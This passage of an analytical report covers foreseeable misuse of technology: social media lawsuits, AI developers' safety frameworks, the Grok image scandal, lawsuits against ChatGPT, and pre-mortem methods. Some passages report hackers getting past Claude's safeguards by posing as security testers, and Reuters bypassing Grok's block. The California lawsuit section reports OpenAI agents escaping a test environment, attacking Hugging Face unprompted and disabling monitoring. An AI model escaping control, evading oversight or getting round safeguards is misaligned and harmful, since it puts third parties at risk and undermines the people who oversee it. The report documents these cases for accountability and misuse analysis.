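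One of the jury's questions is close to the definition of foreseeable misuse. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors had to decide whether the company knew, or should have known, that its design or operation was likely to be dangerous "when used by a minor in a reasonably foreseeable manner". They answered yes. The question covers foreseeable uses whether or not YouTube intended them, so a company cannot avoid it by calling the behaviour misuse. K.G.M. was below Instagram's minimum age of 13 when she joined, so her early use was arguably misuse, and it was very predictable. But her lawyers' main argument was about features that worked as designed.

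Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s difficult home life and argued that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it is a video service more like television, and that she had watched its endless feed of short videos for an average of about a minute a day. The judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed its appeal in July and that YouTube planned to appeal too. The companies have a serious argument about causation, since teenagers become depressed for many reasons, but the jury only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor.

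The largest sum came from a settlement by Meta. In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took the company to trial in Oakland over claims that it had designed its apps to hook children, misled the public about the harm, and improperly collected data from children under 13. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that less than ten days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Totals of about $18 billion include a separate agreement with Texas, covered in the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Florida and New Mexico did not sign. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) noted that the deal still needed a judge's approval at the end of August.

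Most of the changes Meta agreed to make concern time and attention. It will limit teenagers' use at night, hide like counts by default, and let them switch to a non-personalised feed. The requirement to tell children, teenagers and adults apart is probably the most useful against misuse, since a company can't keep unknown adults away from teenagers without knowing which users are adults and which are teenagers.

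About $5 billion of the money is due only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations, in which case Meta must also tighten its own limits. This is a practical way to deal with competition, because Meta loses less by limiting teenagers' time if they cannot move to a rival's app. Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to join.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, data and internal documents, and can report concerns directly to a committee of the states. But the reports will apparently be confidential, so parents will not see how often strangers contact children, and other companies will not learn from the findings.

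### What lawsuits and leaks reveal, and what they select

Without the internal documents, outsiders would have had to rely largely on what Meta published about itself. The company regularly reports how common rule-breaking content is, but an expert witness told the New Mexico court that these reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems are. The 2019 test and the 2020 chat message show how often the company's own recommendations led adults to children, which no outsider could have measured.

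Trials can also show what executives did not see. The day before the August settlement, a lawyer asked the head of Instagram about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety, according to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*. His staff might have been protecting him from knowledge that could be used in court, or restricting sensitive data to the few people who needed it. The settlement ended a trial that could have lasted until October and might have revealed the reason.

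Before these trials, the main source of internal documents was Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who copied thousands of pages and gave them to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and regulators in 2021. Some of them concerned misuse. In 2019 Apple threatened to remove Facebook from its app store after the BBC reported that people were using apps, including Instagram, to sell domestic workers in the Gulf. Facebook acknowledged in an internal document that it had known about the problem before the BBC or Apple raised it. It acted within days of Apple's threat. The company had apparently imagined, investigated and reported the misuse, but did little about it until its business was threatened.

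Haugen's documents also suggest that Facebook neglected countries other than Myanmar. In one year, 87% of the time Facebook budgeted for classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North Americans made up about 10% of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figure excluded the third-party fact-checkers it paid in other countries.

Meta accused Haugen of choosing documents that gave a false picture, and in one well-known case it had a point. A slide said that Instagram made body image issues worse for "one in three teen girls", but the figure came only from girls who had already said that they had such issues. On most other problems in the survey, more girls said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Facebook employees had written the exaggerated claim themselves, but most newspaper readers never saw the rest of the survey.

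Lawyers choose documents even more deliberately, because their job is to win. Those suing a company have no reason to show jurors a misuse that staff noticed and fixed in a week, and the company's own lawyers will show only the successes that help their defence. Finding out how often Meta acted on warnings would require a random sample of them, which no trial has provided. The 2019 test is good evidence that Meta knew about one danger, but it is little help in judging how the company handled the hundreds of others its staff must have raised.

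The choice of cases creates another bias. Most of these plaintiffs are American, and many of the cases concern children, so the records contain far more about Instagram in New Mexico than about Facebook in Myanmar. Companies that settle early, as TikTok and Snap did in the K.G.M. case, also keep more of their documents private.

The records that have become public are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because the company that looked hardest for problems may appear to be the worst. Meta employed many researchers who asked users about bad experiences, and their work now makes up much of the case against it. A rival that never ran such a survey would have no embarrassing figures to hand over, even if its users were in more danger.

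## What AI developers examine and what they leave out

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are the best counterexamples to the claim that organisations neglect misuse. When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind release a major new model, they publish reports known as system cards or model cards, some over a hundred pages long. These reports include tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whereas car makers publish nothing similar about criminals using their cars to escape.

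Tests sometimes change a release before anyone is hurt. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer, although the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

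### Which misuses have thresholds

All three companies have safety frameworks, which name capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred experts they would otherwise need. At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises software that blocks dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions, tests by people acting as adversaries (red teaming), and payments to outsiders who find ways round the safeguards. The policy's other two thresholds concern AI systems that might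 sabotage the work people trust them with, and systems that could automate research.

The table below compares this policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. For each kind of misuse, the middle column lists the companies whose framework includes a threshold for it. The last column draws on 2025 system cards and related safety publications, and counts a test only if the company reported a separate result for that misuse. The companies may have added tests since then, and they surely run some that they never publish.

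| Kind of misuse | Threshold in the framework | Separate test results |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | All three |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | All three |
| Large-scale manipulation | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Self-harm | None | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Planning violence | None | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Harassment | None | OpenAI |
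| Sexual images of real people | None | OpenAI, for its video generator |
| Fraud | None | Mostly part of broader categories |

AI developers examine everyday misuse, but they treat it differently from biological risks. OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a model with a "High" capability in biology until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, but no framework sets a similar rule for a model that does badly on self-harm or harassment. Google's model cards mostly report the safety of ordinary content as an overall change from the previous model, so a reader can't tell whether the new model is more willing to help a stalker.

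Even the thresholds are less binding than they used to be. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. The reason it gives is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The two companies deciding whether to delay a launch for a misuse study faced the same problem, and it applies even to the catastrophic misuse that developers take most seriously.

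### What people do with the models

The same companies publish threat reports on the misuse they have caught. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Another user, who had little technical skill, had used Claude to build ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies, and a romance scam service with more than 10,000 monthly users had advertised Claude as a way to write convincing messages. That November, Anthropic described a spying campaign against about thirty targets, in which Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work for a group that Anthropic believed was backed by the Chinese state. The hackers had got past Claude's safeguards by claiming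 to be security testers.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. These networks mostly used ChatGPT to speed up familiar scams, propaganda and hacking. OpenAI's February 2026 report described similar misuse, including a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, which ChatGPT refused to give. None of these reports describes a biological attack.

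Government warnings from the period are about similar crimes. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were using AI to imitate the voices of senior US officials. The same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would almost certainly make some parts of hacking more effective by 2027.

Cyberattacks are prominent in both the frameworks and the threat reports, while fraud is prominent only in the threat reports. But the threat reports don't cover all misuse, because the teams that write them look for organised adversaries. They can miss people who don't belong to a network, such as a man who uses a chatbot to write cruel messages to his former wife, or a suicidal teenager.

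The best figures on suicidal users come from a separate OpenAI publication of October 2025. The company estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the time. Most of them would have been in distress whether or not they used ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. A product that so many people turn to in a crisis still needs thorough testing of how it responds to them.

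### Grok and photographs of real people

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit other people's photographs with Grok. Thousands of users asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the resulting pictures publicly, often directly under the victim's photograph, and some of them showed children.

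The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not establish how many were made from photographs of real people or without the subject's consent, so the number of victims may be much smaller. Even if only a tenth of the sexualised images were abusive, that would be about 300,000 in 11 days.

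Events before the harm occurred had made this misuse easy to foresee. Apps that remove women's clothes from photographs had existed for years, and San Francisco had sued the operators of several in 2024. Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift had spread on X itself in January 2024. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish such images without consent. When xAI released a video generator with a "spicy" setting that August, a journalist at The Verge got topless videos of Swift without asking for nudity. The same month, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, warned that xAI's image tool could easily become a tool for undressing people.

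Someone at xAI had evidently thought of the problem, since the company's rules banned pornographic depictions of real people. But the risk framework it published in August 2025 concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. There is no public record of what xAI's staff investigated before X introduced the editing feature, or of what they told Musk. CNN reported in January that he had long objected to restrictions on Grok, and that three members of a small safety team had recently left. If CNN's report is right, a better list of possible misuses would not have helped much.

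X first responded by threatening users, saying in early January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, though other people could still use the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office said that this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that it would stop all users from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters journalists then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the subjects had not consented. It still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests.

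Regulators moved faster than usual. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within about two weeks. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images on 16 January. The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January, and French police searched X's Paris office in early February. Officials can act quickly when the evidence is on a public website, but if a stranger makes the same pictures in a private app, the victim may never find out.

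Other companies' safeguards were far from perfect. WIRED had reported in December 2025 that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. xAI differed in offering the feature inside a social network, where one user's success gave others the idea.

### Is a suicidal user misusing ChatGPT?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him and helped him plan his death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, while ChatGPT had brought up the subject 1,275 times. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate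 design choices". Their legal claims include strict product liability, on the grounds that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also argued that the harm came from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by TechSpot. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI said he had broken its terms of use, which require users to follow policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm".

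Lawyers often list every available defence at this stage, so the phrase does not prove that anyone at OpenAI blamed Adam. But the argument that his use was unforeseeable is very weak, because OpenAI had banned that use in its terms and its software was apparently checking for it. As in the cologne and tyre cases, a maker can be liable for a misuse it could have foreseen. Causation is the company's better defence. Someone would have to read the whole record to judge whether 100 suggestions to seek help outweigh the rest of what ChatGPT wrote.

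In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. In October it published results from a new set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the version released in August. OpenAI also said that its standard tests for future models would cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide. These changes are sensible, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the lower figure, but it learned how the August version handled these harder conversations only after people were using it.

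Other families have brought similar cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, says 15-year-old Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems before his conversations with ChatGPT. If that allegation is true, OpenAI cannot rely on earlier risk factors as it does in the Raine case.

The rulings so far have mostly been about where and when to hear the cases. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the Raine case to be coordinated with several others in the California courts, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court, 2026). In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI had asked Seeborg to defer to a similar case in state court, but he doubted that case would settle everything, Daily Journal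 (2026) reports. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law, according to Courthouse News. Neither judge decided whether OpenAI was liable. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families in San Francisco at the end of November, still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

### The Florida State University shooting

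In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the men killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which draws partly on her suit, alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman when the student union was busy, discussed how many victims would attract national attention, and explained how to operate his gun minutes before he used it.

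OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has replied that the constitutional protection of free speech does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

OpenAI's defence is much stronger here than in the Raine case. Students often ask when a building is busy, and gun owners ask how their guns work. Reporting everyone who asks either question would flag thousands of innocent people for every murderer. The alleged questions are alarming mainly in combination, so the case may depend on whether OpenAI could have built software to detect that combination at a reasonable cost. The question about victims is harder to explain, since few people have an innocent reason to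 ask it shortly before asking about a crowd.

Another shooting suggests that better detection is only part of the answer. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a user in British Columbia who had described gun violence, and the company banned the account. According to The Wall Street Journal, some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had anticipated this kind of misuse and detected it, so the failure, if there was one, was in deciding how to respond. Its staff see many violent fantasies that lead to nothing, and few people would want a chatbot company to report them all. OpenAI has since widened its criteria for contacting the police.

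### The states' lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its claims include deceptive marketing, negligence and public nuisance, and it seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe for teenagers although the free version did not check users' ages, and that the company suggested the chatbot could handle users' health and money.

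Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that they filed in eight different state courts but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. They say ChatGPT helped people plan violence, encouraged suicide and delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and repeatedly releasing models without enough safety testing. Texas sued later in October (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and British Columbia had already sued in September, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*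 (2026).

OpenAI says it has built protections for young people, including break reminders and parental controls, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is not very reassuring, because it obscures the few teenagers who use ChatGPT for hours a day. A spokesman called for policies that cover the whole industry rather than one company (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards, in August 2026, a year after the Raines sued.

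These complaints may make OpenAI's record on misuse look worse than it is, because they combine misuse with other problems. A lawyer who trusts an invented court case, or a patient who follows bad medical advice, is using ChatGPT much as its advertisements suggest. It may also be hard to prove that any particular safety claim misled anyone. But OpenAI has less legal protection than Meta did. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. That seems right in principle, since the company's own software writes the answers.

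California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI concerns misalignment rather than misuse. That July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face, though no user had asked them to. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

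### Why catastrophic misuse comes first

Developers can defend their priorities with simple arithmetic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unprotected model would add a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills 20 million people. The expected toll is 200 deaths a year. If better handling of suicidal users would save 50 lives a year, the pandemic deserves attention first. Another reason to put the pandemic first is that nobody can recall a released virus, while a developer can correct a chatbot's bad advice after launch.

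Nobody can measure the 1 in 100,000 probability, however. If the true figure is one in a million, the expected toll falls to 20 deaths and the ranking reverses. More importantly, developers seldom have to choose between the two. Blocking edits that undress real people would not have taken xAI's biologists away from their work, and the company announced such a block within three weeks of the first public outcry. Focusing on the worst outcomes justifies having thresholds for weapons, but not launching the editing feature without a working safeguard.

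Anthropic says that, of the fields in which AI might automate research, it tests AI research itself partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the others. But ease of testing does not explain why developers emphasise weapons. Finding out whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen takes experts, controlled trials and great care, while anyone can type a hundred questions about self-harm and count the bad answers. Ease of testing better explains how developers study everyday harm. They have tended to rely on short, artificial exchanges, but both the Raine case and OpenAI's own later admission concern long conversations with a real person.

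Developers also find some harms easier to admit than others. A warning that a model might help terrorists makes the model sound powerful, and there are no victims to sue. Few customers will miss the answers that a weapons filter blocks. A finding that the current model responds badly to suicidal teenagers has none of these advantages, and fixing the problem may make the product less warm or less fun to use. A company's disclosures can also be used against it in court. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had been able to disable monitoring, and a research report on how hard capable models are to supervise (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

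Fear of embarrassment can't fully explain what developers examine and what they leave out. OpenAI published its estimate of suicidal users while the Raines were suing it, and all three companies test for cyberattacks although their customers pay well for the same skills. Concern about the worst outcomes probably explains why the frameworks set thresholds for weapons, since many of the people who wrote them had worried about such disasters for years. Commercial pressure seems to better explain why they set none for everyday misuse. A release rule against undressing women in images or encouraging suicidal users would restrict the features that bring people back every day, and a developer would probably have to enforce it far more often than a rule about smallpox.

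## Pre-mortems and other structured ways to imagine misuse

A company with no release rule for everyday misuse can still look for it before launch, and the easiest way to start is with a meeting. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the best-known format, the pre-mortem, in which a team assumes its project has failed and explains why. He designed it for projects in general, but it takes little work to adapt to misuse.

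### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007) sets out the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem*. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally not mention for fear of causing offence. The project manager reads out one reason, then each of the others adds a new one, and they keep going until the list is complete. Afterwards the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, suggests in its guide *Premortem* at least six people, an hour for the session and 20 minutes of preparation.

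Having participants write separately stops the first speaker from setting the topic for everyone else. Telling them to assume the project has failed also makes finding faults part of their job. In one of Klein's examples, a team was planning software for military air campaigns. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise can therefore help people report what they already know, as well as imagine new problems.

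### A pre-mortem for misuse

A pre-mortem that asks why a project failed will mostly produce answers about missed deadlines and weak sales. To get answers about misuse, the leader has to tell the team to imagine that, a year from now, the product is notorious for one abuse. Each person then writes down privately who did it, how, and why nobody stopped it.

Answering these questions requires detail, which developers often leave out. Rao and colleagues found that many of the risks in model cards were vague, such as a warning that a model "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". Asking why nobody stopped the abuse also reveals weaknesses inside the company, such as a complaints inbox that no one reads. Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend that AI companies work out before a launch what chain of decisions could plausibly lead to failure.

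A hypothetical company is three months from launching an app that clones a customer's voice from a minute of speech, so that authors can produce audiobooks without spending days in a studio. Eight people attend the pre-mortem, including someone from customer support and an outsider who works with victims of domestic abuse. One writes that the copied voices sound robotic, which is an ordinary fault, so the leader passes it to the engineers. The other answers describe four misuses.

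To rank the possible misuses, the group guesses how many victims each would have in the first year and how badly it would hurt each victim, on a scale from 1 to 10. It also guesses what share of the harm would not happen without the app, since criminals can use other tools. Multiplying the three numbers gives a score.

| Misuse | Victims | Harm to each | Share due to the app | Score | Task | Owner | Deadline |
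|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a relative to ask for money | 2,000 | 5 | 30% | 3,000 | Copy a voice only after its owner has read out a random sentence live | Head of engineering | 8 weeks before launch |
| Making humiliating recordings of a former partner or a classmate | 500 | 7 | 60% | 2,100 | Let anyone, customer or not, report a recording and get the voice blocked within a day | Head of customer support | 4 weeks before launch |
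| Faking a candidate's voice before an election | 5,000 | 1 | 20% | 1,000 | Block the voices of candidates in the next national election | Company lawyer | 2 weeks before launch |
| Fooling a bank that identifies customers by voice | 100 | 6 | 20% | 120 | Ask three banks whether they still do this | Finance manager | 4 weeks after launch |

The election fake's 5,000 victims represent a 5% chance of misleading 100,000 voters. A damaged election is worse than 100,000 small individual harms, so the score probably understates this misuse. The order of the top two is not reliable either. If the app accounted for 20% of the harm from imitating relatives instead of 30%, the score for that misuse would fall to 2,000 and the two would swap places. But the list is good enough to show that the banks can wait and which guesses the staff should investigate first.

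Nothing in the table obliges anyone to delay the launch. The chief executive could agree in advance to delay it if, for instance, more than one in 20 test attempts to copy a voice without its owner's help succeed. This is easier to agree to before anybody knows the result.

Keeping a written record of a pre-mortem has risks. In a note published by the Atlantic Council (2017), Miller and Rosenblum warn that the results of a pre-mortem in government may leak to the press or Congress, and that participants may use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record. A company lawyer who remembers the Pinto memo might also prefer to have no record. But without one, people can forget the tasks they were assigned and nobody can check the deadlines. A reasonable compromise is to record the misuses, the tasks and the decisions,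 but not who suggested what.

### Misuse cases and hostile personas

Misuse cases are a more systematic way to go through a design than a pre-mortem, which depends on what a handful of people think of in an hour. Software engineers often describe a program as a set of use cases, each a short account of how somebody reaches one goal, such as recording a chapter. Around 2000, the Norwegian computer scientists Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed adding misuse cases, which describe what a hostile person might do with the system. Their diagrams show ordinary users and their goals in white and misusers and their goals in black, with arrows marking which use each misuse threatens and which safeguards would counter it.

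In the voice app's diagram, "copy a stranger's voice" threatens "create a voice", and the live sentence counters it. The analyst then asks how a misuser would get round the live sentence. The misuser might ring the victim, pretend to be doing a survey, and ask her to read the sentence out. The analyst adds this as another misuse case, and the company could respond by having every sentence say that the speaker agrees to let an app copy her voice. Working through the diagram this way makes the analyst consider how people will react to a safeguard, which a single round of brainstorming may miss.

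Sindre and Opdahl later compared misuse cases with attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal and branch into ways to reach it. Participants found more threats with attack trees, especially when they had no ready-made diagram of the ordinary uses. Misuse cases therefore seem best suited to teams that have already diagrammed those uses.

Designers also write personas, which are fictional users with names, habits and goals. A hostile persona describes a misuser in the same way. One persona for the voice app might be a woman who works in a fraud call centre, has a daily quota, and will abandon any tool that wastes ten minutes. Another might be a man whose wife has left him. He has little technical skill, but he has years of her voice messages and wants to hurt only her. A ten-minute delay would stop the fraudster but not the husband. Engineers who picture every misuser as a skilled hacker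 may overlook him, although Diana Freed and colleagues found in interviews published in 2018 that abusive partners mostly rely on the ordinary features of phones and accounts.

A vivid persona can also narrow people's attention. In a comparison by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, groups that used hostile personas tended to agree with one another but found only some types of threat. Teams should probably write several personas and base them on what victims and fraud investigators say.

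### More ideas

People who recommend pre-mortems often say the method makes teams 30% better at foreseeing problems. Citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, Klein himself wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington measured how many reasons people gave for an event, not how good the reasons were, so the word "correctly" has no basis. People who imagined that the event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. A team that would have thought of ten problems might think of thirteen, but the extra three could all be silly. The study does support having the leader announce that the project *has* failed, because certainty produced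 the longer lists.

Showing people past harms also helps them identify more possible consequences. *Blip* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) tested a website of the same name, which had about 5,700 summaries of undesirable consequences of technology, collected from outlets such as WIRED and The Verge. Nine computer scientists listed the consequences they could think of or find online for a field such as social media, then used the website to add seven more on average. Six others used it to look for consequences relevant to their own projects, and all found several, in less than 15 minutes on average.

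A catalogue of 5,700 harms was likely to add something, and nobody in the first study had to show that the seven extra harms mattered. Still, the second study is encouraging because the participants were working on real projects. Such a catalogue would have been useful to Apple, since stalkers had used trackers before. It would be less useful to a team whose product makes a new kind of misuse possible.

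Fiction may help people imagine harms beyond those in past cases. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports a study of 45 people in which stories about possible futures led participants to imagine a wider range of harms and benefits. A language model answering in place of human respondents showed the same pattern, though that result is better evidence about the model than about how people think.

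### Better ideas

The most convincing pre-mortem experiment used judges who didn't know which method had produced each idea, as a fair comparison requires. As Collins describes it, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in 2016 and divided them into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The comparison teams used ordinary brainstorming.

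Senior academics then scored every risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both. Teams that did a pre-mortem found significantly more quality risks. The scenario came from a real project that had run into serious problems its planners had missed, and the pre-mortem teams were also better at spotting those problems. This is good evidence that the method can improve the quality of ideas as well as their number. But a torpedo fuse that doesn't work is an ordinary failure rather than misuse, and engineers already have plenty of practice imagining such failures.

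Software can also suggest harms while somebody is designing a product. Farsight, a tool developed at Google, works inside the programs people use to write instructions for an AI model. It shows news reports about similar applications and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, the people they could affect, and how those people might be harmed. Users can edit the suggestions or add their own. The developers interviewed ten Google staff while designing Farsight, and none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they typically thought about harm when designing a product.

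Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight, a tool for identifying an application's possible harms, with 42 people at Google. Participants first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then worked on another application with Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide based partly on Microsoft's advice, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Seven raters, four of whom had worked on the paper, judged the likelihood and severity of the 989 harms without knowing which tool each person had used. Participants got better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight, and they found it more useful than the guide.

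The final task makes this study more informative than the one on Blip, because participants could not copy their answers from the tool. However, the task came minutes after the training and involved a product very similar to the one in the first task. The study also covered every kind of harm, and many of its examples concern ordinary use, such as a writing tutor that gives pupils impersonal feedback, so a team could do well on this test without considering deliberate misuse such as stalking.

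A newer tool, RiskLens, ranks 2,034 past AI incidents by their relevance to a new product. For an email marketing service, it picked a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler program that only compared descriptions picked one in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous challenge. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) reports that the AI model GPT-4o preferred the new tool's choice in 86% of 246 comparisons. GPT-4o had also provided the ratings used to train the tool, so the result partly reflects how well the tool learned to match GPT-4o's judgements. A member of the research team checked 50 of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with 43.

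They also asked 21 people, mostly students and researchers, to rate their own plans for assessing a product's risks before and after using RiskLens. The revised plans scored higher on all 11 measures, including quality and rigour. But the study had no comparison group, and most people who spend over an hour revising a plan will think it has improved. Newer AI models may well be better than GPT-4o at suggesting possible misuses. To find out, researchers would need to compare the models' lists with the misuse that later occurs, which these studies did not do.

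### Changed decisions

A good list of risks helps only if it changes the launch. Several experiments measured people's confidence in a plan, which is more closely tied to the decision than a list is. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins gave 178 university students a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic and assigned each student to one of five conditions. According to Collins, a pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

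Later experiments mostly support the finding that pre-mortems reduce confidence. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) tested 53 students' confidence in a university's plan to make everyone change their passwords after a suspected security breach. Confidence fell more after a pre-mortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing the exercise alone and in a group, although it was too small to rule one out. If groups have no advantage, an employee whose boss refuses to hold a meeting could do a pre-mortem alone.

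Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident before, and nobody could check that because the plans were imaginary. The recovery in confidence is also ambiguous, because confidence should rise when a team has fixed the problem but will also rise when it has merely written "add safeguards" next to it.

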